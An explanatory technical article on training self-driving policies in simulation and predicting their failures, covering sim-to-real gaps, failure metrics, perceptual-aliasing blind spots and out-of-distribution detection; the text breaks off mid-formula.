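# Predicting where driving policies trained in simulation will fail

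## How driving policies are trained in simulation and how their failures are counted

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving system that determines what the car does next. It is nearly always a neural network, trained to turn the car's observations into either a driving action, such as an amount of steering or acceleration, or a short planned path. Developers train many of these policies in a simulator, a program that computes what would happen if the car took a given action, because practice on real roads is slow and mistakes there can hurt people. No simulator matches the road exactly, so a policy that drives well in simulation may still make mistakes on the road in situations the simulator left out or modeled incorrectly.

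Researchers have tried several ways to predict where driving policies trained in simulation will fail. Some measure how unfamiliar a situation is to the policy, some train a second model on the policy's past failures, and some ask people to judge what the policy does. All of these methods depend on how the policy was trained and how failure is defined.

### Learning from reward and learning from recordings

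An observation is whatever the policy receives about the world, such as camera images or a list of nearby vehicles with their positions and speeds. Both kinds of observation omit some information. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, an Apple simulator in which the policy observes where nearby road users are and how fast they move, but not where they are going.

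At each step, the policy receives an observation and picks an action, then the simulator moves every vehicle forward by a fraction of a second and returns a new observation. This is a closed loop because the policy's actions affect what it observes next. In an open-loop test, the policy receives observations from recorded human driving, and the tester compares the actions it picks with the driver's.

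In reinforcement learning, the simulator also returns a reward, a number that measures how well the last step went. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward can be very simple. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) give +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They point out that such a reward does not penalize driving to the destination in reverse.

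Most designers add more terms. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, uses

$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\Big(g_t + \frac{1}{H}\prod_{k} q_{t,k}\Big).$$

Here $h_t$ is a penalty for a hard event, $d_t$ is 1 if that event ends the run, $g_t$ is a one-time bonus for arriving, and $H$ is the length of a run (110 steps). The six $q_{t,k}$ are scores between 0 and 1 for safety, compliance with the rules and comfort. Because the formula multiplies these scores, one score near zero brings the whole product near zero, so a smooth ride can't make up for an unsafe moment.

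Imitation needs no reward. The developer collects recordings of human driving and trains the policy to give high probability to whatever the human did, usually by minimising $-\log \pi(a \mid o)$ over the recordings, where $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability the policy gives to action $a$ after observation $o$. People seldom drift out of their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back in. A small error therefore puts the policy in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where it makes a larger error.

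*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) compares three driving policies at comma.ai, a company that makes driver-assistance software. The policy trained only on recordings passed 5 of 24 simulated tests of settling into a good lane position after a small offset, while the two trained in closed loop passed all 24. Yet the first policy matched recorded human paths most closely, with an average open-loop error of 0.361, against 0.369 and 0.394 for the other two. Predictions based on open-loop error would therefore have been wrong about which policy would drift out of its lane.

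The two methods overlap in practice. The closed-loop policies at comma.ai still learn by imitation, copying actions supplied by a second model that has access to where the human driver ended up. Cornelisse and colleagues use reinforcement learning for about 63 years of simulated driving, but penalise the policy for straying from a small imitation policy. In the successful version that used the least human data, they fitted this imitation policy to 30 minutes of human driving.

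### How much driving now happens in simulation

One GIGAFLOW training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. One network controls all the road users in each simulated world, up to 150 of them, a method known as self-play. Training uses no recorded human driving. The finished policy beat specialist systems on three public benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax), and in long simulated runs it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. In those long runs, every other driver was the same policy with its settings turned towards safety, so the average doesn't predict how often incidents would happen on city streets. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that the work took place entirely in simulation and mostly left out perception.

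GIGAFLOW's training method is also harder to reproduce than it sounds. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu tried a similar method with networks a tenth of the size and a map of their own city. On three sets of CARLA routes, their more experienced policy earned driving scores of 17 to 29, compared with 92 to 99 for GIGAFLOW.

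*DriveZero* turns 922,703 recorded scenes into simulated worlds where the policy can try its own actions. It runs 196,608 worlds at once on 96 processors, and training takes about 21 hours. This first policy receives exact positions, which no real car has. A second policy, which has only cameras, then learns to copy the paths the first one produces, because rendering camera images for billions of steps takes a lot of computation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also has a camera policy copy a teacher that works from positions instead of images. Its camera policy learns while driving among copies of itself, in a simulator that gives up some realism for speed, whereas *DriveZero*'s learns from recorded frames.

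The other recent development is the learned world model, a neural network that generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's motion. Goff and colleagues trained a policy inside one and released it to users of openpilot, their driver-assistance system. *X-World 1.6* (2026), from the GWM Team at the Chinese carmaker XPeng, generates video for seven cameras at once, for both testing and reinforcement learning. The team reports that its road testers noticed better driving afterwards, but gives no road-test numbers. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions in simulated tests after reinforcement learning in a world model. Waymo (2026) says its robotaxis have driven nearly 200 million miles on roads and billions of miles in virtual worlds.

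### Where the simulator and the road part ways

The simplest mismatch between simulation and reality is a kind of road user that the simulator lacks. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a simulator without emergency vehicles. A policy trained in it keeps driving when it should pull over for an ambulance. Waymo's world model can generate an elephant, a tornado or a car-sized tumbleweed, which helps with omissions that engineers think of. Ordinary objects can be left out too. CARLA describes a light pole with a box that extends over the lane, so Sisask and colleagues left poles out of the observations, and their policy occasionally hit one.

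Simulated sensor data can also look different from real data. One simple way to simulate a camera is to take a real image and shift it to a new viewpoint. Goff and colleagues found that this gets the light wrong at night, and that the image smears more as the simulated car strays from the recorded path. A policy can then infer the right correction from the smears, which don't exist on the road. To counter this, they added noise that limits the image-processing network's output to roughly 700 bits of information.

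In early runs at Tartu, the simulated cars took sharp bends faster than real tyres would allow, until Sisask and colleagues capped the grip. They also varied each car's response to steering and acceleration commands by up to 10% in either direction, and hid the size of the variation from the policy. Policies trained without that variation made no meaningful progress even in another simulator, CARLA.

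The behaviour of other drivers is probably the hardest part of a simulation to get right. Recorded cars don't react, so if the policy swerves towards one, it continues along its recorded path. In self-play the other cars do react, but the policy learns to get along with copies of itself. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way, which works among copies but is not what a human driver would expect.

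The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes an extra risk with world models: a policy can learn to exploit the model's errors, choosing actions that look best in the generated world but fail in the real one. One such error, listed in *X-World 1.6*, is that the generated scene may not faithfully restore what was there before a long occlusion.

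### What counts as a failure

Counting a policy's failures requires deciding which collisions were its fault. On Waymax, the GIGAFLOW policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. The Apple team reviewed them all and attributed 55.6% to unavoidable behaviour by the benchmark's own cars, such as swerving into the policy's car, and 41.7% to scenarios that began with the policy's car already touching something. That left five collisions that the policy could have avoided. The developers were judging their own system, so five is the low end of the plausible range. A failure predictor is a model trained to output the chance that the policy will soon fail. If trained on all 187 collisions, it would mostly learn the quirks of Waymax, and the five avoidable ones are too few to learn much from.

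Counting only at-fault collisions, which leaves out cases like being hit from behind, can reverse the ranking of two policies. Cornelisse and colleagues ran their policies among replayed human traffic. Plain self-play collided in 2.7% of scenarios and was at fault in 2.1%. A version anchored to ten minutes of human driving collided more often, in 3.9%, but was at fault in only 1.4%. The error ranges on the at-fault figures overlap.

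What counts as a traffic violation depends on how the rule is defined. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and estimated that about 84% came from a difference in definition. Their training simulator penalised touching the stop line on red, while CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the intersection when the light changes. In the other 16%, the policy exploited a loophole by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane. Penalties also vary between benchmarks, with CARLA punishing running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a car, while nuPlan ignores it and rewards progress.

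Leaving the route is a milder failure. The Tartu policies left it in 45% of CARLA scenarios, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint. A car that turns off there may be driving safely.

The remaining definitions rely on human judgment. Ramakrishnan and colleagues count an action as a failure if a human judge finds it unacceptable, which includes driving on past an ambulance without hitting anything. MIT CSAIL's *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* describes human takeovers, in which a person in the driver's seat takes the wheel only when the car misbehaves. Takeovers are easy to log, but they depend on how nervous the supervisor is, and nobody finds out whether a crash would have followed.

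Composite scores hide these choices. The larger version of *DriveZero*'s camera policy scores 95.3 on the NAVSIM benchmark, above the human driver's 94.8. Within that score, the policy does better than the human on progress (92.5 to 87.5) but worse on avoiding collisions (99.2 to 100). A predictor trained to forecast low composite scores would therefore flag some slow, careful driving as well as crashes.

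### Scoring a prediction

Suppose someone defines failure as a collision within the next three seconds and runs a failure predictor on 1,000 moments of driving. The predictor gives each moment a probability of failure and flags it if that probability passes a threshold. The numbers here are invented.

| | Failure followed | No failure followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 49 | 64 |
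| Not flagged | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of dangerous moments that the predictor flagged, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe moments it flagged, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that were right, 15 of 64, or about 23%. F1 combines precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) in a single number, $2PR/(P+R)$, which here is about 0.36 and stays low if either is low. Plain accuracy is close to useless for rare failures, because a predictor that never raised a flag would be right 98% of the time, while this one is right 94.6% of the time.

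Precision also depends on how rare failures are. If only 2 moments in 1,000 were dangerous, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 3%, or more than thirty false alarms for each correct alarm. Precision measured on a test set with many crashes is therefore a poor estimate of precision in ordinary driving.

None of these measures accounts for the severity of the missed cases. *X-World 1.6* uses a detector to find defects in its generated video, with a recall of 71.7% and a precision of 73.0%. Weighting each camera view by the severity of its defects raises these figures to 86.0% and 87.6%, so the detector's errors mostly involve minor defects. Most driving studies would benefit from adding the same calculation.

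All the figures in the table are for one threshold. Lowering it raises recall but also produces more false alarms. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous moment gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen safe one, so random guessing scores 0.5. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and random guessing scores roughly the share of moments that are dangerous, which is 0.02 in this example. When failures are rare, a predictor can have an ROC-AUC above 0.9 even though most of its alarms are false, and PR-AUC would show this.

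Neither area measures calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of failure. If a predictor is calibrated, about 10% of the moments to which it gives a 10% chance of failure end in failure. Halving all of a calibrated predictor's probabilities leaves both areas unchanged, because the moments stay in the same order, but the predictor then understates every risk by half. A predictor can also be calibrated without distinguishing riskier moments from safer ones. One that gives all 1,000 moments a 2% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated on this table.

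## Blind spots: situations the policy cannot tell apart

Suppose the policy from the simulator without emergency vehicles receives each nearby vehicle's position, speed, size and colour, but nothing about sirens, flashing lights or markings. When an ambulance comes up behind it, the policy receives the same observation as it would for a big white car, so it keeps driving, as it learned to do for such cars. More practice in the same simulator wouldn't help, because its observations don't include the information that should change its action.

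Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues introduced the problem with the ambulance example in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and stated it more fully in their 2020 paper. The underlying condition, called perceptual aliasing, is that different states of the world produce the same observation.

### The formal definition

The 2020 formulation uses two sets of states. $S_{real}$ contains real-world states, described with all the detail needed to determine how to act safely, such as whether the white vehicle is an ambulance. $S_{agent}$ contains the simulator's states, which are the only observations the policy can receive. A function $O$ maps each real state $s$ to an observation $O(s)$, and the policy $\pi$ maps that observation to an action. Because $S_{agent}$ lacks some features of the real world, many real states can produce the same observation.

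An acceptability function $A(s,a)$ records the verdict of a judge who sees the real state. It equals 0 if action $a$ is acceptable in state $s$ and 1 if it is unacceptable, which is easy to read the wrong way round. An observation $o$ is a blind spot, written $B(o)=1$, if

$$\exists\, s \in S_{real}\ \text{such that}\ O(s)=o\ \text{and}\ A(s,\pi(o))=1.$$

An observation is a blind spot if the policy's action is unacceptable in at least one real state that produces it. "Big white vehicle behind" is therefore a blind spot, even though driving on is correct nearly every time the policy receives that observation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues want a model that gives each observation a probability of being a blind spot, in other words a risk map.

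In their experiments, a program judges whether each action is acceptable. It uses action values, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. An action is unacceptable if its value falls short of the best action's value by at least a cutoff $\delta$. The strict version of this test accepts only the best action. For a lenient version, the researchers set $\delta$ at a chosen percentile of the shortfalls of all possible mistakes. At the 95th percentile, roughly the worst 5% of mistakes count as unacceptable. The same policy can therefore have many blind spots or few, depending on how strict the test is.

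### Catcher, a game with two kinds of fruit

The researchers tested their methods on a modified version of Catcher, a simple video game. A fruit appears at a random position at the top of the screen and falls straight down at constant speed. The player controls a paddle at the bottom, which can move left, move right or stay still at each step. The policy observes three numbers: the paddle's horizontal position $x_p$, and the fruit's horizontal and vertical positions, $x_f$ and $y_f$.

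In the training version every fruit is good, and the reward is $W-|x_p-x_f|$, where $W$ is the width of the screen. The policy learns to get under the fruit. A second version stands in for the real world. Its left half works like training, but on the right half some fruits are bad. For a bad fruit the reward is $|x_p-x_f|$, so the player should move away, and there is an extra 100-point penalty for being directly underneath. The policy's input doesn't show which kind of fruit is falling.

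This example uses an invented screen size of ten columns, numbered 0 to 9. Bad fruit can appear only in columns 5 to 9. The table gives the reward after the policy's next move.

| Paddle | Fruit | Policy's move | Reward if fruit is good | Reward if fruit is bad | Blind spot, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Right | 9 | Cannot happen | No |
| 6 | 8 | Right | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| 8 | 8 | Stay | 10 | −100 | Yes |

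In the second row, moving left would have earned 3 with a bad fruit, so a strict judge flags moving right. A lenient judge might not, since the paddle still has time to get away. The researchers chose their lenient cutoff so that the judge would flag getting too close to a bad fruit, which happens in the third row.

### Why confidence cannot expose the error

An obvious safeguard is to have the policy report how confident it is and to call for help when confidence is low. With perceptual aliasing this fails, for reasons that don't depend on how good the confidence score is:

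1. The policy's only information about the current situation is its observation $o$.
2. The ambulance and the white car produce the same $o$.
3. A confidence score is a calculation from $o$ and the policy's weights, and the weights are also the same in both cases.
4. The score is therefore the same for the ambulance and the white car, and any threshold flags both or neither.

The argument also applies to disagreement among separately trained copies of the policy, and to any measure of how novel the observation is that takes only $o$ as input. Adding randomness to the calculation doesn't help, because both cases then give the same distribution of scores.

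The shared score could be low, but it will usually be high, because driving on was right every time the policy received $o$ in the simulator, and training therefore pushed the probability of driving on towards 1. Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention an earlier robot that moves slowly where it is uncertain and faster where it is confident. Such a robot would usually not slow down for an aliased ambulance, because its confidence would be high.

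The conclusion fails if either of the first two premises does. A policy with memory receives a sequence of observations, and the sequence may differ if the cars ahead have started pulling over. A score computed from the raw camera image can also reflect a difference that is missing from the policy's list of vehicles. For example, *PaniCar* (2025) filmed a Ford Fiesta with emergency lights on the roof, for 30 seconds with the lights off and 30 with them on, and ran four object detectors on the video. With the lights on, one detector's average confidence peaked at 10 metres. It fell closer in, where the lights saturated the image, and further away, where they hid the car. This failure occurs near an emergency vehicle, but it isn't aliasing, because the flashing lights change both the image and the detector's confidence.

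### The assumption that makes prediction possible

A risk map has an easier task than a confidence score because it only has to identify the observations that ambulances sometimes produce, without telling the ambulance from the white car. To build the map, people who can see the real state label some of the policy's actions, and a classifier extends those labels to unlabelled observations.

The extension works only if blind spots have something in common that the policy can observe. In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues explicitly assumed that blind spots correlate with features known to the policy rather than occurring at random. For example, a policy may have no feature for "ambulance" but still observe that a vehicle is large and white, as ambulances tend to be. Catcher satisfies the assumption by design, because bad fruit falls only on the right and the policy observes where the fruit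 is. A classifier for Catcher needs to learn little more than that blind spots occur when the fruit is on the right and the paddle is close to it.

Even when the assumption holds, the map flags every big white vehicle. If one in 200 is an ambulance, a person on call to help gets 199 unnecessary requests for each useful one.

An unmarked police car on an emergency call has the size and colour of an ordinary car, so a map trained on ambulances gives it a low probability of being a blind spot. Adding labels for police cars would help little. Ordinary cars constantly produce the same observations, so the map would have to either flag nearly every car or miss the police car.

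*Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of test scenarios for the CARLA simulator, removes familiar cues. In one scenario, the car in front brakes hard with its brake lights disabled. In another, a vehicle takes the policy's right of way at a junction, which only emergency vehicles do in CARLA's standard scenarios. The benchmark tests driving policies, but it would also suit risk maps, which can come to depend on the same cues.

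A feature that only partly correlates with a blind spot gives only partial protection. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a noisy feature that picks out 30% of ambulances. A model can learn to hand control to a human in those cases, but it does not flag the other 70%, and nobody can tell from its output that they exist.

### Errors that resemble blind spots

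Blind spots differ from unfamiliar inputs, the concept they are most likely to be confused with. A policy that has never seen a sofa in the road may still brake for it correctly, while a white van is a blind spot even though it is familiar. The 2019 experiments show how unfamiliarity can mislead, using a simulated three-lane highway where the trees are green in training and red in the test world, a change that should not affect driving. Without the step that discards irrelevant features, the model associated red trees with danger. Every test scene had red trees, so the model always gave the human control.

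Uncertainty is a smaller problem when it shows in the policy's output. A policy that splits its probability between braking and continuing at an amber light may choose wrongly, but a supervising system can detect the split and respond.

Sometimes the car senses the missing feature but the policy ignores it. This is the situation in the 2019 paper by Ramakrishnan and colleagues. On their highway the policy has 106 input features, 27 of which describe the nearest ambulance in each lane. The training simulator has no ambulances, so the policy learns nothing from those 27. The paper defines a blind spot by a gap in action value: a real state $s$ belongs to the policy's blind spots if

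$$Q^{*}(s,\pi^{*}(s)) - Q^{*}(s,\pi(s)) > \varepsilon,$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy for the real world, $Q^{*}$ gives its action values, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest loss that counts. The size of the loss plays much the same role as in the simulated judge's verdicts, but the definition now applies to states instead of observations. A second model that reads all 106 features can flag the ambulance and leave the white car alone. That makes the problem much easier, and results from this setting shouldn't be taken as evidence about true aliasing.

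A policy may also fail near an ambulance for reasons unrelated to what it can observe. In July 2026 the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reported a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). In one incident, a Waymo car stopped across a road in Austin and blocked responders on their way to a mass shooting until a police officer moved it (Land Line, 2026, *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting*). The car may have failed to recognise the emergency vehicles, or recognised them and still stopped in their way. The published accounts don't settle which, and the two faults need different repairs.

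### Separating missing information from noise

*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a Generative Error Model, which uses a record of a person or machine performing a task to infer which mistakes came from missing information and which from noise, such as carelessness or slow reactions. A new sensor or indicator can supply the missing information, while more training or reminders can reduce the mistakes caused by noise.

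The model assumes an observer who knows the real state and the best action in it. The performer may be unable to observe some features, which a vector $b$ records with a 1 for each hidden feature and a 0 for each visible one. The performer fills in the hidden features with a guess, giving an imagined state $\hat s$. With probability $1-\eta$ it takes the best action for that imagined state, and with probability $\eta$ it acts at random. From a record $D$ of states and actions, the observer calculates

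$$P(b,\eta \mid D)\ \propto\ P(b)\,P(\eta)\prod_i \sum_{\hat s} P(\hat s \mid o_i)\,\pi^{*}(a_i \mid \hat s,\eta),$$

where $o_i$ is the $i$-th real state with the features marked in $b$ removed, and $a_i$ is the action taken there. The calculation works because the two causes leave different patterns. A hidden feature produces errors in the states where that feature matters, while noise scatters them everywhere.

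In one test, a program on a 10-by-10 grid had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but it couldn't observe colour, and 10% of its actions were random. From 100 recorded actions, the model gave a 70% probability to the correct answer, that the program could observe position but not colour. It estimated the noise, meaning the share of random actions, much less accurately, with 40% as the most likely value. Including noise in the model was still worthwhile, because when the researchers fixed it at 1% and made 30% of the program's actions random, the model attributed the extra errors to blind spots the program didn't have.

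In the other test, real people studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes and then prepared 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen. The researchers had made the salt and sugar impossible to tell apart. About 24% of the participants' actions were errors, 7% because of salt or sugar and 17% for other reasons. The model could choose up to three hidden locations out of 14, which makes 470 possible answers. It was exactly right about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

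This method would be harder to apply to a car. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that with enough noise, a blind spot plus a little carelessness can look the same as no blind spot and a lot of carelessness. The method can also identify a hidden feature only if the observer has already listed it, so an engineer who hadn't listed ambulances couldn't use it to find out that a policy can't observe them.

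### Predicting errors or retraining the policy

When the observation is incomplete, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue for using people's labels of the policy's mistakes to predict errors rather than to retrain the policy. The ambulance requires pulling over and the white car requires driving on, but the policy receives the same observation for both and can only respond in the same way. Retraining could teach it to pull over for every big white vehicle, which would be a mistake with the white car. A risk map leaves the policy unchanged and shows when to bring in a human, who can see which vehicle it is. The 2019 paper adds that learning the correct policy can take much more data than learning where the current one fails.

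The argument holds as long as the observation stays fixed and no single action suits both cases. Under the definition, the second condition fails if some action $a$ has $A(s,a)=0$ for every real state $s$ that produces $o$, and retraining can then remove the blind spot at $o$. For the ambulance and the white car, easing off and leaving room to pass might be such an action, depending on how strict the judge is.

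Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found in *LEAD* that retraining of this kind can help a great deal. Many camera policies in CARLA, like *DriveZero*'s, copy an expert program that receives exact positions, including those of pedestrians the cameras can't see. The expert brakes for a hidden pedestrian and drives on when there is none, but the policy gets the same images in both cases. The researchers restricted the expert to what the policy's sensors could detect. They also made it brake earlier near visible hazards and drive more slowly in the dark and in heavy rain. With the same network and the same amount of data, the policy's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on a benchmark of long routes, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on a benchmark of short routes. Because the expert changed in several ways at once, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the expert no longer reacting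 to hidden pedestrians.

Developers can also change the observation. CARLA now has a scenario in which an emergency vehicle approaches fast from behind. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, report that earlier policies failed it, one for lack of cameras facing all directions and another for lack of training data. Their own policy has six cameras covering all directions, but it still failed to yield when trained on the smaller dataset. After training with 8,000 additional scenarios, it learned to merge into the slower lane and let the vehicle pass. The cameras made the two situations distinguishable, but the policy also needed enough examples to learn the difference. The paper shows this in an illustrated example and gives no success rate for the scenario, but the scenario is nearly the same as the ambulance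 problem.

Prediction therefore makes most sense as a temporary measure, between discovering that an observation is incomplete and repairing it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2018) describe finding blind spots as the step that makes it possible to improve the representation and the policy. Prediction remains the better choice where the repair would need a sensor that the car doesn't have.

### When almost every observation is a blind spot

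The condition "at least one real state" works in Catcher, which has only two kinds of fruit, but on an open road it may cover nearly every observation. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) uses a CARLA scene in which a parked truck hides pedestrians who walk into an intersection at 1 metre per second. A policy that drives past at normal speed receives the same observation whether or not someone is behind the truck, and its action is unacceptable if someone is. The same reasoning applies to a parked car whose door might open or an oncoming driver who might fall asleep. Slowing down removes some of these blind spots, but almost any speed is too fast for some conceivable state. A map that applied the definition literally would give nearly every observation a probability close to 1, so it would be useless for deciding when to ask for help.

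In practice, a blind spot can go undetected for a while. If one in every 10,000 occurrences of an observation conceals an unacceptable state, a fleet that encounters the observation 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of discovering the blind spot, while a fleet that encounters it 100,000 times is almost certain to. The number of confirmed blind spots would therefore grow with mileage even if the roads became no more dangerous.

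A better measure takes into account how often the bad state occurs and how much harm the action does there:

$$R(o)=\sum_{s:\,O(s)=o} P(s \mid o)\,H(s,\pi(o)).$$

$P(s\mid o)$ is the chance that the real state is $s$ when the policy receives $o$, and $H$ is the harm done by the policy's action. $H$ could be the gap in action value used in the 2019 definition. The numbers below are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

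| Observation | Hidden danger | Chance of danger | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big white vehicle behind | It is an ambulance | 1 in 500 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Parked truck at the roadside | Pedestrian steps out | 1 in 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Clear, straight road | Pedestrian runs out of a ditch | 1 in 10 million | 10,000 | 0.001 |

All three are blind spots under the original definition, but the expected harm at the parked truck is 500 times that on the clear road. Multiplying each expected harm by how often the policy receives that observation would show where most of the total harm arises.

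In the work of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, their lenient judge ignores mistakes below a certain cost, and when they compare ways of combining labels, they give more weight to observations that the policy visits often. But they don't account for how often a given observation hides a dangerous state. An observation that hides an ambulance half the time counts the same as an equally common one that hides an ambulance once in a million times.

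The missing probability, $P(s\mid o)$, is hard to measure for the rare states that matter most. To conclude with 95% confidence that pedestrians step out from behind fewer than one in 20,000 parked trucks, someone would have to record about 60,000 parked trucks and see no pedestrian step out from behind any of them.

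## Out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty scores

Recording 60,000 parked trucks to bound the risk from one rare danger is impractical, and developers often don't know which dangers to count. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection avoids this counting by measuring how much an observation differs from the training data and raising an alarm when the difference is large. Uncertainty scores measure how uncertain the policy's choice of action is. Developers can set up both kinds of alarm using ordinary, successful driving, whereas a predictor trained on past failures needs recorded failures first. Neither alarm can distinguish an ambulance from a white car if both produce the same observation.

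Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish several ways the world can differ from the training data. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes but the correct response to each input, $p(y\mid x)$, doesn't, as when a camera network trained by day has to work at night. In a concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes but $p(x)$ doesn't. If a city changed who has priority at a junction without changing how the junction looks, no measure of novelty would detect the change, because the inputs would be as familiar as before.

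### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from that list. If it has practised only on sunny roads, it usually rebuilds sunny roads well and snowy ones badly. The novelty score is the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image,

$$e(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-x'_i)^2,$$

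where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, $x'_i$ is its rebuilt value and $n$ is the number of pixels (a colour image has three values per pixel). Take an invented image of four pixels. In sunshine the pixels are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the autoencoder returns 0.4, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, so the score is 0.025. In snow the pixels are 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, the autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, and the score is 0.0675.

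Turning the score into an alarm requires a threshold. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) introduces SelfOracle, a tool that calculates the threshold from the errors on normal driving. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to those errors and sets the threshold so that a chosen share $\epsilon$ of the distribution lies above it. One of the paper's fitted curves has shape 15 and rate 392, which gives an average error of about 0.038. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, the threshold is about 0.065, so the invented snow image would raise an alarm and the sunny one wouldn't. SelfOracle also averages the error over recent frames so that a single odd frame doesn't trigger the alarm.

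The test used three steering networks on three tracks in the Udacity driving simulator. Each network had learned from sunny driving. Each then drove every track in sunshine and in seven changed conditions, such as snow, fog, or rain combined with a cycle of day and night, for a total of 72 runs. An alarm counted as correct if it came within a window of about three seconds that ended at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the track. The results for the best type of autoencoder were:

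| False alarms allowed for | Recall | False-positive rate, sunshine | False-positive rate, changed conditions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% recall with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but the detailed results give 4.6% at that setting. The score ranked dangerous moments well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.92, but its PR-AUC was only 0.32, so roughly seven in ten of its alarms were false.

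Recall and precision hardly fell when Stocco and Calzana asked for warnings about six seconds before a crash. Their explanation is that the weather in their simulator worsened gradually, so the images were already unusual long before the car left the road. The tool may largely have been detecting bad weather, which made crashes more likely, rather than the approaching crash itself.

### Distance and density in a feature space

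Comparing pixels gives weight to anything that takes up a lot of the image, including the sky. An alternative is to pass each image through a network $\varphi$ that turns it into a list of features, and then measure the average distance to the $k$ most similar training images:

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(x)}\lVert \varphi(x)-\varphi(x_j)\rVert .$$

$N_k(x)$ is the set of those $k$ nearest images. With two features and $k=2$, suppose a new image lies at (4, 1) and its nearest training images lie at (1, 1) and (0, 4). The distances are 3 and 5, so the score is 4.

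Density methods fit a probability distribution $p$ to the training features and score an input $x$ by $-\ln p(\varphi(x))$, which is high where training examples are scarce. If the only feature is an image's average brightness, and in training it follows a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, then an image with brightness 0.3 is three standard deviations from the mean. Its score is $3^2/2=4.5$ higher than that of an image with brightness 0.6.

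The main baseline for SelfOracle in the 72 runs was a distance score from an earlier tool, DeepRoad. It extracted features with a network trained to classify everyday photographs, reduced them to three numbers, and averaged the distance to the 500 nearest of 3,000 sunny images. Its recall was 33%, with a false-positive rate of 9.7% in changed conditions. Stocco and Calzana wrote their own version because DeepRoad's code wasn't available, and three numbers may be too few to describe a road. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this distance score than against distance scores in general.

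### Disagreement among networks

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. On familiar inputs they tend to give similar answers, because the training data pinned those answers down. Elsewhere their answers can drift apart. If network $n$ of $N$ outputs the steering angle $a_n$, and $\bar a$ is the average, the uncertainty score is the variance

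$$V(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(a_n-\bar a)^2 .$$

Suppose five networks steer 2, 3, 1, 2 and 2 degrees to the right on a sunny bend. The average is 2 and the variance is 0.4. In fog they steer 10, −6, 0, 6 and 0 degrees. The average is still 2, so the car would receive the same command, but the variance is now 30.4.

Dropout sampling gets a similar spread from a single network. It runs the same image through the network $S$ times, each time switching off a random selection of neurons, and takes the variance of the outputs:

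$$V(x)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(f(x;m_s)-\bar f\big)^2 ,$$

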